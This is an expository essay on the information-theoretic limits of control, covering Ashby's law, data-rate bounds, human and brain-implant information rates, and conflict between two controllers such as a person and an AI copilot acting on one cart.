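Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state. They compared *closed-loop* control, in which the controller senses the system and acts on what it finds, with *open-loop* control, in which it acts without sensing. A thermostat is closed-loop, and a car's hand brake is open-loop. Their bound is:

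Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

Here Δ*H* is the reduction in the system's entropy, *X* is the system's initial state and *C* is the controller's action. Each bit of information that the controller gathers about the system lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could remove without sensing.

Their simplest system is a single binary digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can either leave alone or flip. Flipping the digit without reading it leaves it just as uncertain, so open-loop control removes no uncertainty. A controller that reads the digit and flips it only when it is 1 always ends with 0, so one bit of sensing removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor misreads the digit one time in ten, the final digit is wrong one time in ten. The reading then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the digit, and the controller removes the same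 amount of uncertainty.

If a controller had an action that set the digit to 0 from either state, it wouldn't need to sense anything. Such an action works like thick walls in Ashby's version of the law, because both merge different states regardless of which one is present. In the aerial example, turning the aerial blindly removes no uncertainty, so Touchette and Lloyd's bound gives the same result as Ashby's.

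The way the open-loop term is calculated matters. Suppose a marker is equally likely to be at any of four positions, so its entropy is 2 bits. One lever moves the marker to position 1 if it is at 1 or 2, and leaves it in place if it is at 3 or 4. The other lever moves the marker to position 1 if it is at 3 or 4, but moves it from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Pulling either lever without sensing the marker's position removes only half a bit. A controller that senses whether the marker is in the first two positions or the last two, and picks the lever to match, always brings it to position 1. This removes all 2 bits, so one bit of sensing seems to remove an extra one and a half bits.

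*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, avoids this problem by defining the open-loop term as the most that a blind action could remove from *any* initial distribution. In this example, this term is 1 bit, which the first lever removes when the marker is at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Adding the 1 bit from the sensor gives the 2 bits.

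### Enough variety can still fail

The law gives a minimum that a regulator may not be able to reach. Ashby's largest table has nine rows and three columns, so at least three outcomes must remain, but the best rule for that table leaves five. Part of the reason is that one row has the same outcome in all three columns, and that outcome appears nowhere else in the table.

A regulator can also misuse the information it has. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that tries to return an object to zero using a noisy reading of its position. If the sensor's typical error is as large as the uncertainty about the position, and both follow a bell curve, the reading carries half a bit of information about the position. Moving the object back by the full reading doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because the sensor's error replaces the original uncertainty. Moving it back by half the reading reduces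 the uncertainty by the entire half bit.

Low variety isn't always what people want, either. The bold rule in the heating table leaves only two temperatures, but one is 8°C. A householder who likes 20°C would rather run the heater at full power on the three coldest days, making the room 8°C, 12°C and 16°C on those days. If the six kinds of weather are equally likely, this raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 1.8 bits, but the room is never further from 20°C than under the bold rule and is often closer.

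The amount of variety also depends on how finely someone measures. As the outdoor temperature falls from 20°C to 0°C, the thermostat with a gain of 6 kilowatts per degree lets the room drift from 20°C to 19.2°C. On a thermometer marked in whole degrees, 21 different outdoor temperatures produce only two indoor readings, 19°C and 20°C. On one marked in hundredths of a degree, they produce 21. By the second count the thermostat has removed no variety, even though it has reduced a 20-degree swing outdoors to a 0.8-degree swing indoors. Ashby recognised that variety can depend on how well the observer can tell things apart.

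Someone must therefore specify which disturbances matter and which outcomes are acceptable before reaching a practical verdict. Touchette and Lloyd likewise treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

A regulator needs information about disturbances, but Conant and Ashby argued that it must also be a model of the system it regulates. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. If its actions in one state sometimes led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of those outcomes was more common overall. They concluded that designers of regulators must build models and that the brain must model its environment. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing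 The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that this is a very weak sense of "model", since a regulator that just copied its input would qualify. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that in some set-ups even a regulator that took the same action in every state would qualify.

Wentworth's repair adds a need for memory. The regulator receives some data, has to store as little of it as possible, and learns only later which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest store that still allows the best decisions is equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system, given the data, which most people would call a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead make the theorem apply to every good regulator by changing what having a model means. They prove that if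 a regulator can keep a system within a "good set" of states indefinitely, an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it senses more. These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, can be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes. Success at regulation is therefore weak evidence of a rich internal model, unless the task also requires memory and versatility.

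### Whose outcomes count as good?

Virgo and colleagues stress that an observer chooses the good set, rather than it being a physical property of the system. The observer might be the designer of a robot, or a biologist with a hypothesis about what an organism evolved to do. Low entropy doesn't identify the good set. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that is an excellent regulator by the entropy measure because it reliably brings a room to 350°F (about 177°C).

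Ashby's smallest table, with three disturbances and three responses, shows this too. Every row contains each of the outcomes *a*, *b* and *c* once. The regulator can therefore produce any one of them every time, using a different rule for each. The variety of the disturbances and responses is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which outcome somebody wanted, or who wanted it.

Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He argued that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, had only one man-power of capacity as a regulator. Ashby valued this claim for being exact and left its truth to be tested later. Even if it is correct, it limits only how many disturbances Hitler could counter personally. Officials who dealt with the rest could still have been pursuing Hitler's aims, so a person who can regulate very little of a country might still set its targets.

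The law can show who is not doing all the compensating. Suppose eight equally likely errors (3 bits) can throw the robotic arm off course, each needs a different correction, and the paralysed person's brain signal can distinguish only two commands in the time available. The person can then remove at most 1 of the 3 bits. If the arm still reaches the cup every time and nothing else is helping, the AI copilot must be supplying at least the other 2 bits, regardless of who is officially in charge.

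But a single bit is also enough to choose between a cup and a glass, so the same person could still set the target. So anyone who uses the law to argue that an AI with more responses would end up in charge needs a separate argument about whose choice the system follows.

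## How fast and how well connected must a regulator be?

Ashby's law counts the responses available to a regulator but doesn't account for how long they take. The person guiding the robotic arm could choose between only two commands in the time available. With three times as long, they could send three commands in a row, which is enough to identify any of the eight errors. That works if the error stays the same in the meantime, but many errors grow until something corrects them. A regulator therefore needs enough variety *per second*, and it has to respond before the error is too large to cancel.

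### An error that keeps doubling

When a 30-centimetre ruler balanced on a fingertip starts to tip, its lean doubles about every tenth of a second. Engineers describe the simplest process of this kind with one equation:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* × *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the error at step *t*, *u*(*t*) is the controller's action, and *a* is the factor by which the error grows in one step if nothing acts on it. With steps of a tenth of a second, *a* is about 2 for the ruler. A process is *unstable* if *a* is greater than 1 or less than −1, because any error then grows.

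A controller can stabilise such a process only if it receives information fast enough. The *channel capacity* of a connection is the most information per second that it can carry reliably. According to the *data-rate theorem*, the connection from sensor to controller must carry more than log₂|*a*| bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions of this theorem, and Nair and Evans with a version for processes with random disturbances.

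The reasoning behind it is short. Suppose the controller's information places the top of the ruler somewhere within a range of 16 millimetres. After one step that range has doubled to 32 millimetres. A one-bit message can report which half of the range the ruler is in, which brings the range back to 16. The controller can then push the ruler so that this range is centred on the upright position, but pushing only shifts the range and can't narrow it. The table shows how wide the range is after each step and message:

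| Bits per step | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 mm | 32 mm | 64 mm | 128 mm |
| 1 | 16 mm | 16 mm | 16 mm | 16 mm |
| 2 | 16 mm | 8 mm | 4 mm | 2 mm |

In general, a range of width *L* grows to |*a*| × *L*, and a message of *R* bits divides it into 2^*R* parts. The range shrinks only if 2^*R* is greater than |*a*|, or equivalently, if *R* is greater than log₂|*a*|. With fewer than |*a*| parts, at least one is wider than the original range, however the designer divides it. More memory or computing power in the controller doesn't help. The result also fits Touchette and Lloyd's bound, since each doubling of the range adds one bit of uncertainty and each bit of sensing removes at most one.

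A regulator therefore needs more than 10 bits per second to control an error that doubles every 0.1 seconds. Checking the error more often doesn't change this figure. With steps of 0.05 seconds, *a* falls to about 1.41 and the requirement falls to half a bit per step, but there are twice as many steps.

Two companion papers extend the result. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* examines noisy connections, where a garbled message can make the controller push the wrong way. The error then keeps growing until later messages correct it. Over many ordinary noisy channels, even the best possible controller leaves very large errors far more common than a bell curve would predict. Its second part covers processes with several unstable errors and finds that each requires its own stream of messages. Someone balancing a ruler on each hand would need more than 20 bits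 per second.

### Why bandwidth can't make up for delay

If the controller takes 0.2 seconds to react, an error that doubles every 0.1 seconds quadruples before the controller responds. This delay matters mainly because draughts and an unsteady hand keep disturbing the ruler, and the controller has no information about the most recent disturbances. Without them, a controller with an exact model could calculate the ruler's present position from its position 0.2 seconds ago and the controller's own actions since then.

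Suppose a new nudge of up to 1 millimetre arrives every tenth of a second. If three in a row push the same way, the oldest has grown to 4 millimetres by the time the reply to it begins. The next has grown to 2 and the newest is still 1, so the total error is 7 millimetres. The table shows the smallest error that the best possible controller could guarantee never to exceed:

| Channel capacity | No delay | 0.1-second delay | 0.2-second delay |
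|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits per second | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 20 bits per second | 2 mm | 5 mm | 11 mm |
| 30 bits per second | 1.3 mm | 3.7 mm | 8.3 mm |
| 100 bits per second | 1.0 mm | 3.0 mm | 7.0 mm |
| Unlimited | 1 mm | 3 mm | 7 mm |

The entries in a column soon stop improving as capacity increases. Extra capacity makes each report more precise, but no report can include a nudge that hasn't happened yet. A controller with 20 bits per second and no delay does better than one with unlimited capacity and a delay of 0.1 seconds. A controller with a delay also needs more authority, because the error grows during the delay, and an error that has quadrupled takes four times as much action to cancel.

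Delay also limits gain. In the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and colleagues developed *crossover models* of how pilots and other trained people steer machines. In these models, people adapt to the machine so that together they remove errors at a speed proportional to the size of the error, after a delay of a few tenths of a second or less. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, that speed has to stay below about 7.9 millimetres per second for each millimetre of error. Someone who corrected faster than that would still be correcting errors that had already gone, and the machine's swings would get bigger.

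For an unstable process, the gain has to be high enough to correct the error faster than it grows, but low enough to avoid these swings. With a 0.2-second delay, no gain does both if the error doubles faster than about every 0.14 seconds. A person then has to anticipate, for example by watching how fast the ruler is tipping as well as how far. A metre rule is easier to balance because its lean takes about 0.18 seconds to double.

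### How quickly people react and choose

People typically need 0.2 to 0.25 seconds to press a button when a light comes on. The delay of about 0.13 seconds in Powers and colleagues' tracking model suggests that continuous tracking can be somewhat quicker. Part of this time is spent on seeing, since the brain takes up to 0.1 seconds to process a complex image, according to *Artificial Stupidity*.

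Having more options slows people down further. *Artificial Stupidity* also describes Hick's law, which says that the time a person takes to choose rises linearly with the entropy of the alternatives. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the information rate in such choice experiments at about 5 bits per second. At that rate, choosing among eight equally likely corrections takes about 0.4 seconds longer than choosing between two, and in that time the doubling error grows sixteenfold. A person with enough variety to satisfy Ashby's law can therefore still choose too slowly to control the error.

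Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that people act on information at about 10 bits per second. For each task, they estimate how many different outcomes a person could produce in a given time, allowing for how likely each one is. They ignore variations that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

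Tasks with little movement give rates similar to typing, which suggests that the typist's fingers are not the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Since a scrambled cube carries about 65 bits, this is roughly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits took in about 5.

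Ten bits per second is a round number, and Zheng and Meister list some activities well above it, such as reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39. Part of the spread depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for speech when it is analysed by sounds and about 13 when it is analysed by words. All these rates are tiny compared with what reaches the senses. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

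### Does the brain work faster than that?

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that this estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks.

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. The calculation assumes 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. It treats every joint as independent of the others and every moment as independent of the one before, but a knee that is bent now will probably still be bent a tenth of a second later. Zheng and Meister allowed for this sort of predictability when they counted 1 bit per typed character, so the two figures aren't comparable.

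The two sides consider different quantities. Zheng and Meister measure how fast a person's choices determine the outcome of a task, while Sauerbrei includes everything the nervous system handles, even reflexes. The data-rate theorem applies to the route from the controlled process, through the person and back to the process. This covers less than Sauerbrei's quantity and may cover more than Zheng and Meister's. Signals that keep the person standing don't count because they don't help with the ruler, but a practised hand movement does count, even if the person never consciously chose it.

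Ten bits per second isn't a proven ceiling on skilled manual control, but Zheng and Meister list 10 to 12 bits per second for the best performance in laboratory movement tasks, which suggests that the ceiling for deliberate movements isn't much higher. The reaction delay is firmer evidence that people can't control very fast processes, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts bits.

### What brain implants have achieved

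A brain-computer interface bypasses the muscles, and the fastest ones now match able-bodied people using a mouse. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, reports that a participant in a trial by the implant company Neuralink controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that the best result in a Stanford study less than a decade earlier was 3.7.

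Other implants decode attempted speech or finger movements into text. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares three of the speech systems, and Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes one for typing. The systems' developers report speeds in words per minute. The table converts the words into bits by assuming, as Zheng and Meister do, five characters per word and 1 bit per character. It doesn't adjust for mistakes.

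| Implant | Reported speed | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements | 22 words a minute | 1.8 | Scientific American |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 words a minute | 5.2 | 江流川 |
| Neuralink speech implant | 75 words a minute | 6.3 | 江流川 |
| University of California, San Francisco speech implant | 78 words a minute | 6.5 | 江流川 |
| Neuralink cursor | – | 11.32 | Antipov |
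| Paradromics benchmark | – | Over 200 | Paradromics |

The speeds don't show the large improvement in accuracy. The Stanford system got 23.8% of words wrong in 2023, while Neuralink's got 5.8% wrong in 2026 with a vocabulary of the same size, but Neuralink's result comes from one participant's first week. At the University of California, Davis, a man with the paralysing disease ALS has used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he works full time with it.

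Paradromics reports a much higher rate than the others: over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or over 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. Its rate is higher because it measures how much the device can read from a brain, with no person choosing what to send. The test animals were sheep, according to Live in the Future. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first human participant had used the implant to speak in real time in her own words. That is a better test of communication, but it isn't a measurement of bits per second.

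### A wider wire and the same decisions

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes between an implant's capacity, the brain states that software can decode from its signals, and what the person selects and confirms. More electrodes increase the implant's capacity and usually help with decoding. They also reduce errors and spare the person slow or tiring movements, which is why implants can help paralysed people so much. But they don't necessarily help the person decide faster.

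Jiang again uses the example of a Rubik's cube. A skilled solver decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which sequence to use. Each turn also takes a lot of detailed finger work, but practised movements and touch guide this without further decisions. An implant that replaced the fingers would speed up the turn, but the solver would still have to decide on the next one.

Decoding more of the brain can also pick up signals the person doesn't intend to act on. A word that is active in someone's language system may be one of several candidates, and people often prepare a movement and then cancel it. Software that acted on every such signal would have a high bit rate, but some of its output would be things the person had decided against. Prediction can save the person some work, as in the mode Neuralink has shown in which the cursor jumps to the predicted target, but the user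 has to notice and correct wrong guesses.

Zheng and Meister apply the same reasoning to Elon Musk's hope that a high-bandwidth implant will let people keep up with AI. They predict that Musk would communicate through one at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. Neuralink has since reported 11.32 bits per second, which is close to their prediction. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past this limit. Jiang is more cautious because existing measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies or interfaces, and so can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Jiang leaves the size of any such stream as a question for experiments.

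An implant could still improve regulation by cutting delay. If it saved 50 milliseconds out of 200, an error that doubles every 100 milliseconds would grow 2.8-fold before the reply instead of fourfold. Seeing the error and deciding what to do about it would take as long as before.

AI systems have no comparable limit on output. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model, produces about 400 characters per second. By Zheng and Meister's method of counting, that is about 400 bits per second, forty times the typist's rate. Zheng and Meister also mention that in StarCraft tournaments, AI programs may play against people only if the programs are slowed to a rate of action that humans can sustain.

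But a high output rate doesn't guarantee a quick reply. If the language model took one second to begin its answer, an error that doubled every tenth of a second would have grown about a thousandfold by then. The model would be worse than a person at balancing the ruler, despite its far greater bandwidth. A small program that only read a sensor and drove a motor could respond within milliseconds. Whether an AI part is the faster regulator therefore depends on the delay between sensing and acting, which its output rate doesn't measure.

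### Which processes are beyond a person?

An error that doubles every tenth of a second is near the limit of what people can control, and one that doubles every hundredth of a second is far beyond it. Controlling the faster error takes more than 100 bits per second, and in 0.2 seconds the error grows about a millionfold. Training, a better display or an implant would not let a person control it. Keeping such a process steady requires a faster controller or a change to the process itself, such as balancing a longer ruler.

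Limits on reaction time and information rate hardly matter for slow processes. Controlling an error that doubles every hour requires only slightly more than one bit of information per hour, and the error grows by about 0.004% while a person reacts. An AI that responded a thousand times faster would gain almost nothing from its speed, although it might be more attentive late at night.

Some processes are stable without any controller. Suppose an error halves every tenth of a second on its own, so that *a* is 0.5. According to the data-rate theorem, stabilizing it then requires no information. If a new nudge of up to 1 millimetre arrives every tenth of a second, the error can never exceed 2 millimetres, even without correction. A controller with no delay could reduce that maximum to 1 millimetre, while a person with a 0.2-second delay could reduce it only to 1.75 millimetres.

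Keeping a stable process within a narrower range than it would settle into on its own requires information. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) relates the information a controller needs per second to how fast uncertainty about the system would begin to grow the moment control stopped. Faster growth means the controller needs more. A room's temperature drifts slowly when its thermostat fails, so very little information is enough to control it. A householder could do the job by hand, turning the furnace up and down through the day, but most people leave it to the thermostat because they would rather spend their time on other things.

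The robotic arm presents both kinds of problem. If its motors hold it still when no command arrives, a person sending 2 bits per second can slowly steer it to the cup. But if the cup starts to tip in the gripper, its lean doubles in well under a tenth of a second, so only the copilot or another fast controller could catch it. Zheng and Meister suggest that paralysed people who can speak could similarly direct an exoskeleton with a few words, such as "sip beer", and leave the movements to the machine.

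## What happens when two controllers act on the same variable?

When a paralysed person tells an exoskeleton to "sip beer" and the machine works out the movements, both have the same target. If their targets differ, they work against each other, which perceptual control theory calls *conflict*. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), a blog post, quotes Powers's 1973 definition, in which two systems try to control one quantity "with respect to two different reference levels". Neither can remove its own error without creating one for the other, so they push in opposite directions. Powers's example is two people who arrive at opposite sides of a swinging door. Each person finds the door moving the wrong way and pushes harder, whereas two rocks that rolled into each other would just stop.

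### Two targets for one cart

Suppose a person and a machine are both holding a cart on a track. A spring pulls the cart towards its resting place, and each newton of force against the spring moves it 1 centimetre further away. The person is trying to keep the cart 20 centimetres from its resting place, while the machine's reference is 30 centimetres.

The cart's position *q* depends on the person's push *o*₁, the machine's push *o*₂ and any disturbance *d*. Each of the two pushes in proportion to its own error, with a gain of *G*₁ or *G*₂:

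- *q* = *o*₁ + *o*₂ + *d*
- *o*₁ = *G*₁ × (*r*₁ − *q*)
- *o*₂ = *G*₂ × (*r*₂ − *q*)

Substituting the pushes into the first equation and collecting the terms in *q* gives:

*q* = (*G*₁*r*₁ + *G*₂*r*₂ + *d*) / (1 + *G*₁ + *G*₂)

Suppose the person's gain is 10 newtons per centimetre and the machine's is 90. With no disturbance, the cart settles at 2,900/101, or about 28.7 centimetres. That is 8.7 centimetres past the person's reference, so the person pulls back with 87 newtons. It is also 1.3 centimetres short of the machine's reference, so the machine pushes forward with 116 newtons. Holding the cart there takes only the difference, 29 newtons, and the rest of the effort cancels out.

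Raising the gain of a single controller hardly changes how strongly it acts, but raising the gains of two controllers in conflict makes both act much more strongly. If both gains were ten times higher, the cart would move by only a quarter of a centimetre, but the person and the machine would each exert about 900 newtons. Powers argued that conflicts inside one person are similar, and that better control systems make them more violent and disabling. He thought that such conflict put parts of the brain out of action as effectively as cutting them out with a knife.

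In the heated house, the thermostat compensated for disturbances and the householder set the target, but on the cart the machine does most of the compensating and most of the target-setting. If a bystander leans on the cart with a steady 10 newtons, the cart moves only 0.1 centimetres, and the machine supplies about nine-tenths of the opposing force. Raising the machine's reference by 1 centimetre moves the cart 0.89 centimetres, while raising the person's target by the same amount moves it 0.10.

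The householder can turn the thermostat's dial, but the person at the cart can only push. Being able to change the reference of the machine, the stronger controller, would help this person far more than extra strength. If the person could turn the reference down to 20, the machine would hold the cart at 19.8 centimetres by itself and the person could let go.

### When the machine runs out of force

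The machine's advantage also depends on its authority. Suppose its motor can push with at most 50 newtons. Its output is then a constant 50, and the cart settles where *q* = 10 × (20 − *q*) + 50, which is 22.7 centimetres. Other limits give other positions:

| Most the machine can push | Cart settles at | Person's pull | Machine's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 28.7 cm | 87 N | 116 N |
| 100 N | 27.3 cm | 73 N | 100 N |
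| 75 N | 25.0 cm | 50 N | 75 N |
| 50 N | 22.7 cm | 27 N | 50 N |

If the machine's force is limited to less than 75 newtons, the cart ends up closer to the person's target than to the machine's, even though the machine has nine times the gain. Raising the machine's gain further would change nothing, as with the furnace on the coldest night.

A machine at its limit also stops compensating. It pushes with 50 newtons whether or not someone leans on the cart, so the person alone must oppose any added force. A steady 10 newtons now moves the cart by 0.9 centimetres instead of 0.1. Raising the machine's reference has no effect, while moving the person's target by 1 centimetre moves the cart by 0.91. The person is now both the effective regulator and the reference-setter, but holds the cart less steady than the machine did. The machine's constant push still affects the cart's position, since without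 it the cart would settle at 18.2 centimetres.

Limits can equally defeat the person, as pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX found when software moved a more powerful control surface than theirs.

### Controllers that keep pushing harder

So far, the person and the machine have each left some error uncorrected. Many controllers instead add up the error over time, so their push keeps growing as long as any error remains. Engineers call this integral control and often use it because it removes the small steady error that a simpler controller leaves.

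Suppose that each centimetre of error changes the person's push by 1 newton per second and the machine's by 9. Starting from rest, the cart reaches 29 centimetres within about half a second. There the person is 9 centimetres from the target and pulls back 9 newtons harder every second. The machine is only 1 centimetre from its reference, but it reacts nine times as fast, so its push also grows by 9 newtons per second. The two changes cancel, and the cart stays at 29 centimetres. After ten seconds the person is pulling with 87 newtons and the machine is pushing with 116, much as before, but both forces are still growing, which can't be seen from the cart's position.

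This can't go on for ever, because one of them will reach a limit:

| Person's limit | Machine's limit | First to reach a limit | Cart ends up at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 100 N | Machine, after 8.2 seconds | 20 cm |
| 60 N | 100 N | Person, after 7.0 seconds | 30 cm |
| 100 N | 125 N | Machine, after 11 seconds | 25 cm |

When both limits are 100 newtons, the machine reaches its limit first because it is working against the spring as well as the person. The person's pull keeps growing until it reaches 80 newtons and the cart is at exactly 20 centimetres. If the person's arm is tired and can exert only 60 newtons, the machine brings the cart to exactly 30 centimetres. In the last row, the machine can exert slightly more force than the person, but not enough to bring the cart to 30 centimetres, so both end up at full force and neither reaches its target.

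Making the machine faster barely changes this. If it reacted a hundred times as fast, the cart would sit at 29.99 centimetres instead of 29 while the two opposed each other. The forces would grow by about 10 newtons per second, because the person's reaction determines that rate. With equal limits of 100 newtons, the machine would reach its limit after 7 seconds instead of 8.2, and the cart would still go back to 20 centimetres.

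The controllers' speed therefore determines where the cart stays while they oppose each other, and its final position depends on their force limits. Which matters more depends on how long the conflict lasts. With limits of 1,000 newtons each, the cart would stay near the machine's reference for almost two minutes, which in many tasks is long enough to cause damage.

### A target that nobody chose

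The sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated this kind of conflict at a 1993 meeting of perceptual control theorists, as the psychologist Martin Taylor describes in *PPC Vol 3* (2023). Two controllers with different references acted on one variable, and neither could bring the variable to its own reference. Yet an observer who pushed on the variable would have found that it resisted as if a single controller were holding it steady. This apparent controller's gain was the sum of the two real gains, and its reference lay between the two real references, closer to that of the controller with the higher gain.

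The cart behaves as if a single controller with a gain of 100 and a reference of 29 centimetres were acting on it. A tester who looked only for opposition to disturbances would conclude that some controller had that reference, but neither the person nor the machine does. The tester could detect the conflict by measuring the forces or asking the person to let go.

McClelland's controllers accumulated error over time, so their conflict escalated until one reached its maximum output. The apparent controller existed only until then. After that, the other controlled the variable alone, though it still had to push against the weaker one's full force, as the person does at the cart.

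McClelland named this kind of joint stabilisation *collective control* and later applied it to society. Grinnell College's *Kent McClelland* page lists a 2004 article subtitled "Constructing Order from Conflict" and a 2014 article with a computational model of how conflicts escalate.

Taylor extends the idea to crowds with a thought experiment. Players stand around a large, slippery table and slide pebbles at a puck to knock it towards a target. No player can aim well enough to steer the puck alone, but with many players throwing, the errors average out and the puck glides towards the target. If a manager only points vaguely at the table, each player aims for a slightly different spot. The puck then moves to the average of those spots and jitters around it, and that average may not be any player's target. If the manager secretly gives two groups different targets, the puck tends to move whichever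 way more pebbles push it. A larger or faster-throwing team therefore has the same kind of advantage as a controller with a higher gain.

An observer can even be wrong about what the players are controlling. Taylor imagines two people who see an object from slightly different angles. One controls the sum of two quantities, *x* + *y*, and the other controls 1.2*x* + 0.8*y*. Someone who disturbed the object and watched the response might conclude that a single controller was keeping 1.1*x* + 0.9*y* constant.

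Taylor argues in *Powers of Perceptual Control* that conflict keeps a variable steadier than either controller would alone, although both have to exert more effort. The cart shows this effect, but the benefit is small. A steady force of 10 newtons moves it 0.099 centimetres with both in control and 0.110 with the machine alone. The pair exerts 203 newtons to achieve this, while the machine alone would need about 30. The benefit would be greater for two controllers of similar gain. Taylor calls the effect stiffness and suspects that a healthy nervous system is full of such low-level conflicts.

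### Conflict between two hands, and between two people

In *Invitation to the Dance*, Bourbon (1990) compared three ways of controlling a cursor: one person with one handle, one person with two handles, and two people with one handle each. Bourbon found that a control-theory model accurately predicted the results in each case. According to Mansell, in *Perceptual Control Theory as a Framework for Modelling the Function and Dysfunction*, another of Bourbon's control-theory models matched one individual's tracking over five years, with a correlation above 0.95.

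In *Conflict and Control*, Marken (1992) varied how much two of a person's goals conflicted. The participant used a mouse to hold a cursor at a fixed point while disturbances pushed it up, down and sideways. Moving a mouse sideways normally affects only the cursor's horizontal position. Marken made each direction of mouse movement affect both its horizontal and vertical position, so correcting one tended to disturb the other.

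A small calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose that 1 centimetre of sideways mouse movement shifts the cursor 1 centimetre sideways and 0.9 centimetres up, and that 1 centimetre of forward movement shifts it 0.9 centimetres sideways and 1 centimetre up. To undo a sideways disturbance of 1 centimetre without changing the cursor's height, the participant has to move the mouse 5.3 centimetres sideways and 4.7 centimetres forward or backward. If both 0.9s were 1s, no movement would work, because the two coordinates would always change by the same amount.

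Marken's participant controlled the cursor less and less well as the goals approached full conflict. A model with two independent controllers, one for each coordinate, moved the mouse in almost the same way. Both had trouble only while the disturbances kept changing. Without disturbances, both found the right mouse position even when the goals were close to full conflict. This is a mailing-list report of an informal experiment, without error figures, so it is suggestive at best.

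Marken noticed that two good controllers in conflict perform much like two bad ones. Training or a higher gain can help a bad controller but won't resolve a conflict. For example, if a person and an AI copilot steer a robotic arm badly, an engineer might raise the copilot's gain. But if the cause is that the person and the copilot have different targets, the person will then have to push harder to have any effect.

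Two people can waste effort even when their goals are compatible. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had pairs of people move one virtual object, each using a handle attached to a robot. The object's position was the sum of the two handles' displacements. One player saw only how far the object had moved along one axis and had to bring it to a target on that axis. The other did the same for the perpendicular axis. Simulated springs made it tiring to move either handle far.

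The least tiring solution is for both players to push diagonally, at 45°, so that each helps the other. Each handle then moves only about 0.7 times as far as it would if both players pushed along their own axes. But a player whose partner is pushing diagonally can save effort by pushing only along their own axis, which leaves the partner with more to do. If both do this, they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

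Four pairs played the game, and on average they tended towards the Nash equilibrium. Four other people played both roles at once, one with each hand, and on average they tended towards the cooperative 45°. Individual games varied a good deal. The result was clearer in a second game, in which the players chose how far to one side to push and their choices determined the stiffness of both springs. All eight pairs tended strongly towards the Nash equilibrium, and all eight people who played with both hands preferred the cooperative solution. The pairs began each set of 40 trials by choosing at random and cooperated less as the set went on.

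These players couldn't see each other's hands and had to discover from the forces alone how their choices affected each other. Braun and colleagues note that people cooperate almost half the time in the usual version of the second game, where they choose between two stated options. Two people who share a task only through its physical effects may therefore be unusually bad at cooperating. A person who feels a machine only through a handle or a steering wheel is in a similar position.

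### What if one of them gives way?

People don't keep their references fixed, as the arithmetic above assumes. Two people at a swinging door usually resolve the conflict within a second or so, because both want to get through the doorway and one of them can stand back and still do that. Perceptual control theory allows for this. Mansell describes a hierarchy in which higher-level systems set the references of lower ones, so a person can change a low-level target to serve a higher goal. A slower process called reorganisation varies the properties of the control systems, including their gains, until the errors shrink. Marken saw a possible sign of this when the participant's gain seemed to change slightly in the hardest conditions.

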